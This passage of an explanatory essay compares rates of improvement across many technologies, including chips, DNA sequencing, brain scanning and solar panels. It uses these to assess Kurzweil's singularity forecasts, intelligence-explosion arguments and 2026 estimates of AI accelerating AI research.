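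This calculation assumes that making more refrigerators causes the price to fall. The manufacturers' association told the department that the curve was merely an empirical relationship with no theoretical basis, and Van Buskirk notes that changes in pricing or the move to global supply chains could produce the same pattern. Even so, companies have a reason to keep investing in a product when there is a large market for more of it. As computing has become cheaper, buyers have kept finding uses for more of it, while a household with a working refrigerator seldom needs another.

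## How rates compare across hundreds of technologies

Refrigerators became cheaper as time passed and as factories made more of them, but the history of one product can't show whether time or production mattered more. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing many technologies. Their results also show how unusual chips are and which technologies brain scanning resembles.

### Time or production

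Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and memory chips, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested several formulas for how costs fall. A generalised form of Moore's law makes cost depend only on time:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936, makes it depend on x, the total number of units ever made:

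cost = B × x^(−w)

Wright's law is the experience curve that the Department of Energy uses for refrigerators. For each technology, the researchers chose a past year, fitted the formulas to the data up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were nearly as good.

The two laws nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Suppose total production grows at 30% a year while costs fall at 10%. Then w = 1/3, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about a fifth. Someone with only these figures could attribute the falling costs to either time or production. Lafond and colleagues (2017) later compared the two laws in *How well do experience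 curves predict technological progress?* and found that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

Wartime production is a better test, because governments order more weapons for reasons that have little to do with falling costs. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military production in the Second World War in which experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. If that holds more widely, a product with few buyers, such as a research brain scanner, will improve more slowly than one that sells in millions, unless its makers can use parts from a bigger industry.

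Nagy and colleagues also disputed Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled people. In their data, computing improved unusually fast, but the exponential shape of its curve is ordinary. Beer, for example, also improved exponentially, but more slowly.

### Progress as a random walk

A rate is of limited use in a forecast without some idea of how far wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this by treating progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

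y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level and does not return to the old trend line, so errors accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast.

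Solar panels make a good example. They cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and since 1980 their price had fallen by about 10% a year, halving every seven years. Over the same decades the price of coal showed no long-term trend, and nuclear power became more expensive. With μ = −0.10, the middle forecast for 2030 is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt

With K = 0.15 and m = 33, the standard deviation is 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. Farmer and Lafond found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, and allowing for this raises the standard deviation to about 1.03. On the logarithmic scale, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations, so the range is found by dividing and multiplying $0.15 by about 7.5. It runs from $0.02 to $1.13, a more than 50-fold spread after 17 years, even with 33 years of data on a steadily improving technology. There is about a 5%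 chance that panels cost no less in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond checked the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew about as the formula predicts. Forecasts improved when they used longer records, so the rates must have been fairly stable. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of what accelerating returns would produce. But most records covered only 15 or 20 years, so few were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that much longer records of computing show growth faster than exponential.

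In their table, costs fell at a median rate of 7% a year among the 53 technologies with clear improvement, which halves a cost in about ten years. Most of the 53 are industrial chemicals, and nothing outside electronics and genomics improved faster than 12%. The next rate above that is 36%, for laser diodes, followed by memory chips at 45%, transistors at 50%, hard drives at 58% and DNA sequencing at 84%. These are logarithmic rates, so a rate of 50% cuts the cost by 39% each year. On the same scale, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes grew at 9% a year up to 2011, and the cost of connectomes has fallen at 13%. Both rates are much closer to the 12% for polyester fibre than to the 50% for transistors.

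Even 7% probably overstates what is typical. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including corn, petrol and nuclear power. The data came from earlier publications, and people are more likely to collect prices that are changing. The transistor's rate is also out of date, since its cost seems to have stopped falling.

### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

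Few technologies have good records of cost or performance, so Singh and colleagues used patents instead. They took 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 and grouped those that shared both an American and an international classification. This gave 1,757 groups of at least 100 patents, which they call technology domains. Together, these domains contain 97% of the patents.

They then measured how central each patent was. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, which links them into chains, and a central patent lies on many of the chains between older and newer inventions. Citation habits vary by field and period, so the researchers compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the network. They averaged the results for each domain to get a number X between 0 and 1, and estimated the domain's yearly rate of improvement, k, with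 a formula of the form

ln k = a + bX

The values of a and b come from data on 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had already measured. Technologies whose patents were more central tended to improve faster, perhaps because they build more on advances elsewhere.

The estimated rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. A summary by the think tank ITIF (2020) gives the top rate as 288.8%, but the preprint has 228.8% in both its abstract and its tables. The average is 19%, pulled up by a few very fast domains. The median is about 12%, based on a curve fitted to the whole distribution, which means doubling in just under six years. The true median may be a little lower, since more than 60% of the domains improve at less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than the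 36.5% a year that the researchers use for Moore's law. The 20 fastest domains are all software, while the slowest include candles, handles, clothes hangers and hammocks.

These are predictions, as the researchers told MIT News. Nobody measured how much hammocks improved, for example. An earlier test of the method, *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020), found that centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in measured rates, leaving more than a third unexplained.

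Individual estimates can be far off. The patent-based estimate for solid-state memory is 41% a year, close to the 45% that Farmer and Lafond found for the cost of memory chips. But the estimate for magnetic storage is 19.5%, while the cost of hard drives fell at 58%. The estimate for combustion engines, 14%, implies that engines became about 235 times better between 1976 and 2015, and it is hard to think of a measure on which they did. The highest estimate, 228.8%, is even less credible. Because the rate is an exponent, it implies that performance multiplies by e^2.288, or almost ten, every year, and by nearly nine billion in a decade. Researchers have rarely measured progress in software, so there was little data to calibrate the formula there. The general pattern, that most technologies improve slowly and a few improve fast, is more trustworthy, because Farmer and Lafond found it in actual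 prices.

Batteries improve by an estimated 13.3% a year, which doubles their performance in about five years. The patent group used for this estimate also includes fuel cells, so the rate is only a rough guide to the batteries in phones and cars.

### DNA sequencing and a sudden change of rate

Kurzweil cited the human genome project as a precedent for brain scanning, and the cost of reading DNA has since become a favourite chart of people who argue for accelerating technology. The American institute that helped to lead the project, NHGRI, tracked what its sequencing centres spent. From the figures in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, one can divide the record into three periods:

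| Period | Cost of a human genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to just over $500 | a little under 3 years |

The steep fall began when the centres switched to a second generation of machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. The later figures are also for an easier task because, according to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, they assume that analysts already have a reference genome to guide them. But that difference can't account for a fall of more than 900-fold.

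Extending the first trend from 2007 would have put the cost of a genome in May 2022 at about $14,000, while extending the plunge from 2011 would have put it at a hundredth of a cent. Farmer and Lafond's model would at least have shown that any forecast was very uncertain, because the yearly shocks in sequencing costs were almost as large as the drift (0.83 against 0.84).

Prices have kept falling, but the newest figures come from sellers. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, gives a price of around $200 per genome, down from $1,000 in 2015. Human Progress (2026) reports that a rival, Element Biosciences, announced a $100 genome in February 2026, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October. If these prices are comparable, the fall from $1,000 to $60 in 11 years is a halving every 2.7 years, about the same as NHGRI's rate since 2011.

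They can't be compared with NHGRI's costs, which include labour, administration and a share of the price of the machines. Complete Genomics, another manufacturer, explains in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* that when companies advertised the "$1,000 genome", they meant the chemicals alone. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British laboratory, could sequence a genome for around $500 in 2022 and was still paying about that in February 2024, according to its *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024).

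The fall in sequencing costs gives some support to the expectation that brain maps will become cheap quickly. The forecast of $1 per neuron by 2030 requires costs to halve every nine months for five years, and sequencing costs fell faster than that for four years. But sequencing prices before 2007 gave no sign of the sharp drop that followed, and the earlier trend in connectomics can't show whether brain-mapping costs will fall as sharply.

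### The rates side by side

The table ranks the technologies on one scale, from fastest to slowest. For costs, "improvement" means growth in what a dollar buys. "Measured" means that someone recorded the quantity itself, although some records are short or consist of only two endpoints.

| Technology and period | Improvement per year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can do, latest trend | 10-fold | 3.6 months | measured |
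| Network-management software, 1976–2015 | 9.9-fold | 3.6 months | estimated from patents |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2007–2011 | 5.5-fold | 5 months | measured |
| Efficiency of AI pretraining, recent | 3-fold | 7–8 months | estimated from a model |
| Computing per dollar, 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | measured |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2001–2007 | 53% | 1.6 years | measured |
| AI accelerators, performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | measured, with some estimated prices |
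| Transistors per chip, 1971–2026 | 41% | 2 years | measured |
| Data rate of brain recording, 2008–2025 | 31% | 2.6 years | measured |
| Words per minute through a brain implant, 2006–2023 | 29% | 2.7 years | measured |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2011–2022 | 28% | 2.8 years | measured |
| Medical diagnostics, 1976–2015 | 26% | 3 years | estimated from patents |
| Neurons in the largest connectome, 1986–2026 | 17% | 4.4 years | measured |
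| MRI voxel volume, mid-1980s to 2024 | 15% | 5 years | measured |
| Batteries and fuel cells, 1976–2015 | 14% | 5.2 years | estimated from patents |
| Connectome cost per neuron, 1986–2025 | 14% | 5.3 years | partly estimated |
| Solar panel cost, 1980–2013 | 11% | 7 years | measured |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 1950s to 2011 | 9.8% | 7.4 years | measured |
| Transistor density, TSMC's N2 to A14, 2025–2028 | 6–7% | 10–11 years | company plan |
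| Cost of light, 1800–1992 | 4.3% | 16 years | measured |
| Refrigerator efficiency, 1972–2010 | 4.1% | 17 years | measured |
| CPU performance per dollar, 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | measured |
| Hand tools, 1976–2015 | 2.8% | 25 years | estimated from patents |
| Fastest Intel desktop clock speed, 2004–2024 | 2.5% | 28 years | measured |
| MRI field strength, 1999–2023 | 2.2% | 32 years | measured |
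| Refrigerator price, 1987–2010 | 1.9% | 37 years | measured |
| Airliner cruising speed, 1958–2011 | 0% | none | measured |
| Forks | unknown | unknown | no data |

A doubling means different things in different rows of the table. Doubling the number of neurons in a recording is a different kind of gain from doubling the number of transistors, and a rate can look fast because the technology started from almost nothing. A single technology's rate also depends on what is measured. Chips appear near both the top and the bottom of the table, and MRI's rates are also spread out, though less widely.

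### Why some technologies improve faster

One explanation for the difference in rates is that some technologies can shrink more than others. For decades, shrinking transistors made chips faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient at the same time, but a refrigerator can't shrink much because it has to hold the same amount of food. Most of the fast-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table handle information, which can take up almost no space.

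Brain scanning gains much less from shrinking, because neurons stay the same size. Smaller voxels make MRI scans much slower. Smaller electrodes do less damage and fit more recording sites into the tissue, but they can't detect neurons any further away.

Technologies may also improve at different rates because their parts depend on one another to different degrees. In the model in Basnet and Magee's *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), inventors in every field draw on the same exponentially growing stock of ideas, but some fields can use those ideas more easily than others. If changing one part of a machine forces changes in others, many good ideas fail. Suppose an improvement to one part has a 50% chance of being compatible with each part it touches. If it touches one other part, half of these improvements work, but if it touches five, only about 3%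 do. Singh and colleagues suggest this as a reason why software improves quickly, since programmers deliberately divide programs into modules that they can change separately. In the model, rates also depend on how strongly performance responds to a design change, such as miniaturisation.

The evidence that investment explains the differences in rates is mixed, though it is the most obvious explanation. If money were the main cause, domains with more patents should improve faster, but Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain explained only about 2% of the differences in estimated rates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had predicted those rates from patent scores adjusted for differences between fields. Patent counts are also a crude proxy for spending.

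A technology may still need money to stay on its trend. Chipmakers, for example, needed ever more researchers to sustain Moore's law. Spending could therefore matter a great deal within one industry but explain little of why chips improve faster than candles, since no budget would double the performance of candles every two years.

### Did Kurzweil choose favourable examples?

Critics often accuse Kurzweil of basing his law only on technologies that fit it. The studies partly support this criticism, because chips, memory and DNA sequencing are among the fastest-improving technologies on any list. Magee, who began measuring rates of improvement in 2003, told MIT News that "a lot of things" were not keeping up with Moore's law.

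Kurzweil replies that his law covers only information technologies. As a group, these do seem to improve faster than other technologies. Singh and colleagues placed 174 of their domains in computing and communications. Of these, 106 (61%) have estimated improvement rates above the one for Moore's law, compared with about 6% of all other domains.

But the reply works only if people can identify an information technology without knowing how fast it improves. Otherwise the law is true by definition, since any slow technology can be ruled out afterwards. Kurzweil himself has not kept strictly to information technologies. He has offered solar cells as an example of exponential progress, although solar panels produce electricity and their price has fallen about as fast as the prices of several plastics.

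A reasonable definition of information technology is technology that collects, stores, sends or processes information. Brain scanning fits this definition because it produces data. Parts of the work are also ordinary computing. Software traces the neurons in a connectome, and cheap light sensors from the phone industry have improved microscopes. The software and sensors can improve about as fast as computing does.

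The rest of the equipment, such as MRI magnets and implanted electrodes, has little in common with a computer. Based on patents, the technology for measuring electric and magnetic fields, which includes MRI, is estimated to improve by 21% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. That is close to the average for all technologies and well below the average for computing.

So Kurzweil's restriction doesn't save his claim about scanning. Brain scanning has not doubled every year on any long record, even if it counts as an information technology, and if it doesn't count, the law gives no reason to expect that it will. DNA sequencing, which also collects information from biological material, did improve that fast for a while after engineers found a way to read millions of fragments in parallel. Protein barcodes and expansion microscopy might do something similar for preserved brains. This would be harder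 for living human brains, because the skull, the blood supply and the patient's safety limit how many instruments anyone can use at once.

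## How much the case for a singularity depends on exponential trends

Brain scanning has not kept up the yearly doubling that Kurzweil claimed, and general-purpose processors improve far more slowly than they did in 2001. This directly weakens his forecast, because he gets his dates by extending such trends. Other arguments for a singularity don't specify a rate of progress, so slow progress in scanning does little to weaken them. They depend on whether machines that help build better machines would cause self-reinforcing growth.

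### Arguments without a curve

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't depend on when people build the first such machine, or on whether they get there through faster chips, scanned brains or a lucky discovery.

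The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a more formal argument in 2010. He argued that people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the later ones. The argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

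A hypothetical example shows how much the case for a singularity depends on this thesis. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more capable, capability rises a thousandfold after 73 generations. If every generation takes a year, this is ordinary exponential growth and takes 73 years. If each generation also works 10% faster than the one before, any number of generations fits into 11 years. But if each improvement is only nine-tenths as large as the last, the machines never become more than 2.7 times as capable as the first one.

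Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what Turing did. Both replies seem right. The thesis may be true, but one example from the 1930s and 1940s can't show that it would hold through dozens of generations of machines.

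Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, separated these lines of thought into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger one. The table lists the stronger claims and what measured trends can add to them.

| School | Strong claim | What measured trends add |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict when it will cross a threshold | Nearly all of the evidence |
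| Event horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Nobody can predict what happens after minds smarter than people exist | A rough idea of when such minds might arrive |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size | A rough idea of when this might begin, but not how fast it would go |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. It also means assuming that the new minds would not change the pace of chip development, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

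A later forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, concluded that the accelerating change and event horizon schools had done best, because AI had advanced as computing power grew and not in one leap. A commenter objected that no singularity had happened yet, so nobody could say which school was right. That objection is hard to answer, because all three schools would expect steady progress before machines can do research.

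### How a rate becomes a date

The wait for a threshold equals the number of remaining doublings times the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same proportion. Starting in 2005, 40 doublings at one per year would end in 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity. At 1.7 years per doubling, the recent rate for AI accelerators, they would end in 2073.

Underestimating the threshold by a given factor adds a fixed number of doublings. If the threshold turns out to be a thousand times higher than expected, or about ten doublings, the date is delayed by 20 years at a two-year doubling time and by 74 years at the older rate for electrodes. A bad estimate of the threshold therefore changes the date less when exponential growth is faster.

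Estimates of the computing needed to replace a human brain differ by much more than a thousandfold. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Kurzweil's figure is 20 times higher. Whole brain emulation needs more, because the computer has to simulate the brain's parts as well as match its abilities. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 10²² for the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ for a model that also includes the cell's metabolism.

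At the end of 2025, $1 million spent on the average mix of AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The table projects that figure forward at the growth rate from recent sales and at the slower rate that Epoch AI found for older graphics chips.

| What the computer must do | Operations per second | $1 million buys it, doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
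| Match the brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | already | already |
| Emulate simplified spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2030 | 2032 |
| Emulate each neuron's electrical behaviour | 10²² | 2052 | 2065 |
| Emulate metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 2069 | 2090 |

The level of detail chosen for the emulation matters more than the assumed growth rate. The emulation dates are also too early, because they are based on prices for 8-bit arithmetic and a simulation of cell chemistry would need more precise numbers.

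The electricity required makes the bottom row even less believable. At the efficiency of an Nvidia H100, 10²⁵ operations per second would draw about 7 terawatts, roughly twice the world's average electricity use. Even if chips became 200 times more efficient, which may be near the limit for their present type, the emulation would need 35 gigawatts, so the price of the hardware would hardly matter.

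Emulation also needs a brain map. If mapping costs keep falling at their historical rate, mapping a human brain will cost more than $100 billion until around 2059. The computing needed for the spiking model becomes available around 2030, so the lack of a map would delay emulation, and doubling the pace of chip progress would not make it happen sooner. If mapping costs instead halve every nine months, the map and the computing both become available around 2030.

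A plan that needs several technologies has to wait for the slowest, and it is less likely to be ready by a given date than any one of them. If three technologies each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three will be ready is only one in eight. But if several plans could lead to the same goal, it will be reached when the fastest one succeeds. Kurzweil's case combined the trends in computing and brain scanning, so slow progress in scanning delays his main route to machine intelligence, but not necessarily machine intelligence itself.

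### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* in 2011 that better chips and brain scanners might not be enough for a singularity, even if they arrived on time. Faster hardware would need software to match, and they thought that writing it required a scientific understanding of human cognition. They argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially, because as researchers look more closely at a natural system, they find more special cases and need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

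Kurzweil replied that they had overestimated the complexity of the brain's design. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that describing the brain. He argued that this is too little to specify trillions of connections individually, so most of the brain's structure must come from repeating a few patterns, and researchers would need to understand only those patterns.

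The reply limits the length of the genetic recipe, but a short recipe can be very hard to understand. The roundworm's genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes before any compression, which is about as much as Kurzweil allowed for the human brain. Researchers have had the worm's wiring map for 40 years and still can't reproduce most of its behaviour. A genome also leaves out what cells and their surroundings contribute, and everything a brain learns.

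The evidence so far favours Allen and Greaves on brains, but their assumption that capable software first requires a theory of cognition has held up less well. Developers of today's language models set up a network and a training objective and let computers adjust billions of numbers, without first working out how people think. They only partly understand the finished models. A complexity brake may still slow efforts to explain these models, but it did not prevent developers from building them.

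### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad argues more broadly that exponential trends are not enough for a singularity. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Most advocates propose growth much faster than a doubling every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such rapid growth need unusually strong evidence.

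His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first and nobody puts them back. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites the rising number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in who works on them.

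He also points to bottlenecks. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 90% of a task is sped up, the whole task can never become more than 10 times faster, however fast that 90% becomes. In AI research, the slow part could be running a training job or building a chip factory or power station.

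Even if this arithmetic is right, a great deal could change. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, and researchers could use the time they save to work on the slow tenth or find a way to do without it. Thorstad's bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to an explosion over days or weeks, which would leave no time to build anything, than to a decade of unusually fast progress.

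He also objects that intelligence hasn't grown in proportion to computing. Leading chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Thompson and his colleagues' finding that exponential computing brought only linear gains, though that result depends partly on the units used to measure the gains, as the chess ratings showed. Good's argument requires only that a machine be better at designing machines, not that it be any particular number of times more intelligent. But the argument doesn't establish how much better each new design would be, which can't be determined from transistor counts or Elo ratings.

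### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Feedback and diminishing returns pull in opposite directions. A small model shows what decides between them. Let X be the level of a technology and L the amount of research labour, and suppose that

growth rate of X = c × L × X^(−β)

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do all the research, L has to keep rising or growth will slow. The chip industry's effective number of researchers rose 18-fold in 43 years, a logarithmic rate of 6.7% a year, to sustain an assumed 35% in transistor density. That makes β about 6.7/35, or 0.19. Each doubling needed 2^0.19 = 1.14 times as many researchers as the one before.

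Now let machines do the research, so that L rises with the technology itself, as X^p. The equation becomes

X′ = cX^(1 + p − β)

This is the growth equation X′ = gX^φ from Sandberg's survey, with φ = 1 + p − β. Progress speeds up if p is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if p is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the last. If the first one takes a year, the outcomes are:

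| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 years | after 2 years |

When φ is near 1, fading and exploding growth differ little over the first ten doublings. An observer might need years of data to tell 0.9 from 1.1, even though only the formula with 1.1 ever reaches infinity.

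The model also shows that diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress accelerates. With the chip industry's β of 0.19, progress would accelerate if each doubling of the technology increased research labour by more than 14%. If the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to computing, p would be 1 and φ about 1.8. Bloom and his colleagues, who made the chip estimate, found a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With that value and the same p, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. Whether progress would accelerate therefore depends on whether AI research is more like the chip industry or the whole economy, and estimates for AI research are rough.

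Sandberg describes a model in which accumulated capital, such as machines and buildings, contributes to research alongside knowledge. Growth can then become explosive with a fixed population, even if neither knowledge nor capital would be enough alone. This is one reply to Thorstad, because a growing stock of machines could more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. The reply fails if research also needs something that can't grow as fast, such as time for experiments.

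The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modeled feedback in computing in 1985. In his model, which Sandberg also sets out, money buys artificial researchers who join the human ones, and the doubling time of computing per dollar is inversely proportional to the size of the combined community. If the doubling time starts at four years and spending initially adds artificial researchers at a rate of one whole human community a year, growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the spending, this takes about 21 years.

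These dates depend on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, which did not hold in the chip industry. Solomonoff's model has no β, so it leaves out the effect that Thorstad considers decisive.

Hyperbolic formulas have also failed after fitting the past well. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Sandberg notes that the population has not followed the curve since about 1970. People began to have fewer children, which the formula didn't account for. He accepts that a formula can describe a real acceleration until some other factor takes over, but warns that people who believe in a singularity tend to fit models that contain one. Some economists do the opposite and choose equations that rule out explosive growth.

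### Getting there without the trends

Exponential growth isn't strictly necessary for a singularity. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. Machines eventually pass the human level, and people who paid little attention to them when they were far below it would experience the crossing as sudden. If Good is right, the feedback of machines designing better machines could begin at that point, after decades of linear progress.

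Another argument for a singularity comes from economic history. The economist Robin Hanson found that world output over the past two million years fits three periods of exponential growth, doubling about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate was roughly constant within each period, so nobody could have foreseen the next period by extending the trend. If another change multiplied the growth rate as much as the previous two did, output would double every 9 to 16 days. But two earlier changes are far too few to show that a third will come, or that it would be as large.

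Hanson has also modelled an economy with machine workers. It grows at least ten times as fast as today's, partly because factories can make machines to meet demand, while people take years to grow up. He did not need to assume that technology would improve faster as the economy grew. Sandberg considers it one of the firmer results in the field that cheaply copied minds would probably lead to very rapid growth. The falling price of computing then matters mainly because it determines when a machine worker becomes cheaper than a person.

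Brain scanning has mattered less than Kurzweil and McCabe expected. Developers built today's leading AI systems without scanned brains, by training them on text, images and problems with checkable answers. Artificial neural networks draw loosely on early neuroscience but not on connectomes. This approach is closer to McCabe's fallback plan, in which cheap computing would let researchers search for a working mind without understanding it. Scanning would become essential only if this approach stalled well short of human ability, or if the aim were to copy particular people.

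Computing remains important because developers have relied on ever larger training runs to build AI systems. If computing had improved as slowly as refrigerators, developers might still have built such systems eventually, but probably many decades later.

How much future growth in computing matters depends on which parts of the work of improving AI are taken over by AI itself. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, or chip production. If better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, an intelligence explosion could begin on existing chips. If it isn't, adding better chip designs might be enough, and after that, adding more factories. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only new training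 runs, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2026 METR looked for the software loop inside Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining test results for released and unreleased models, reviewing data on computing and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

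The measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3- to 3-fold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) He notes that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make this reading harder to maintain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and only 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

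METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of the pace is therefore a credible estimate from people who saw the data, but it has a wide margin of error, and the 80% figure is more of a judgement.

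Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Better software is only one source of better models, alongside training compute. If software progress did all the accelerating, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two- to threefold. Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increased, then

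software progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

and labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also run out faster when people use them up faster, so Cotra guesses at about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, although people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

The assumption that only labour increased may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. He uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half. He infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives,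 so the figure shows how sensitive METR's estimate is to this assumption but doesn't replace it. If he is right, the software loop still depends on the growth of computing, and a shortage of chips or money would slow it.

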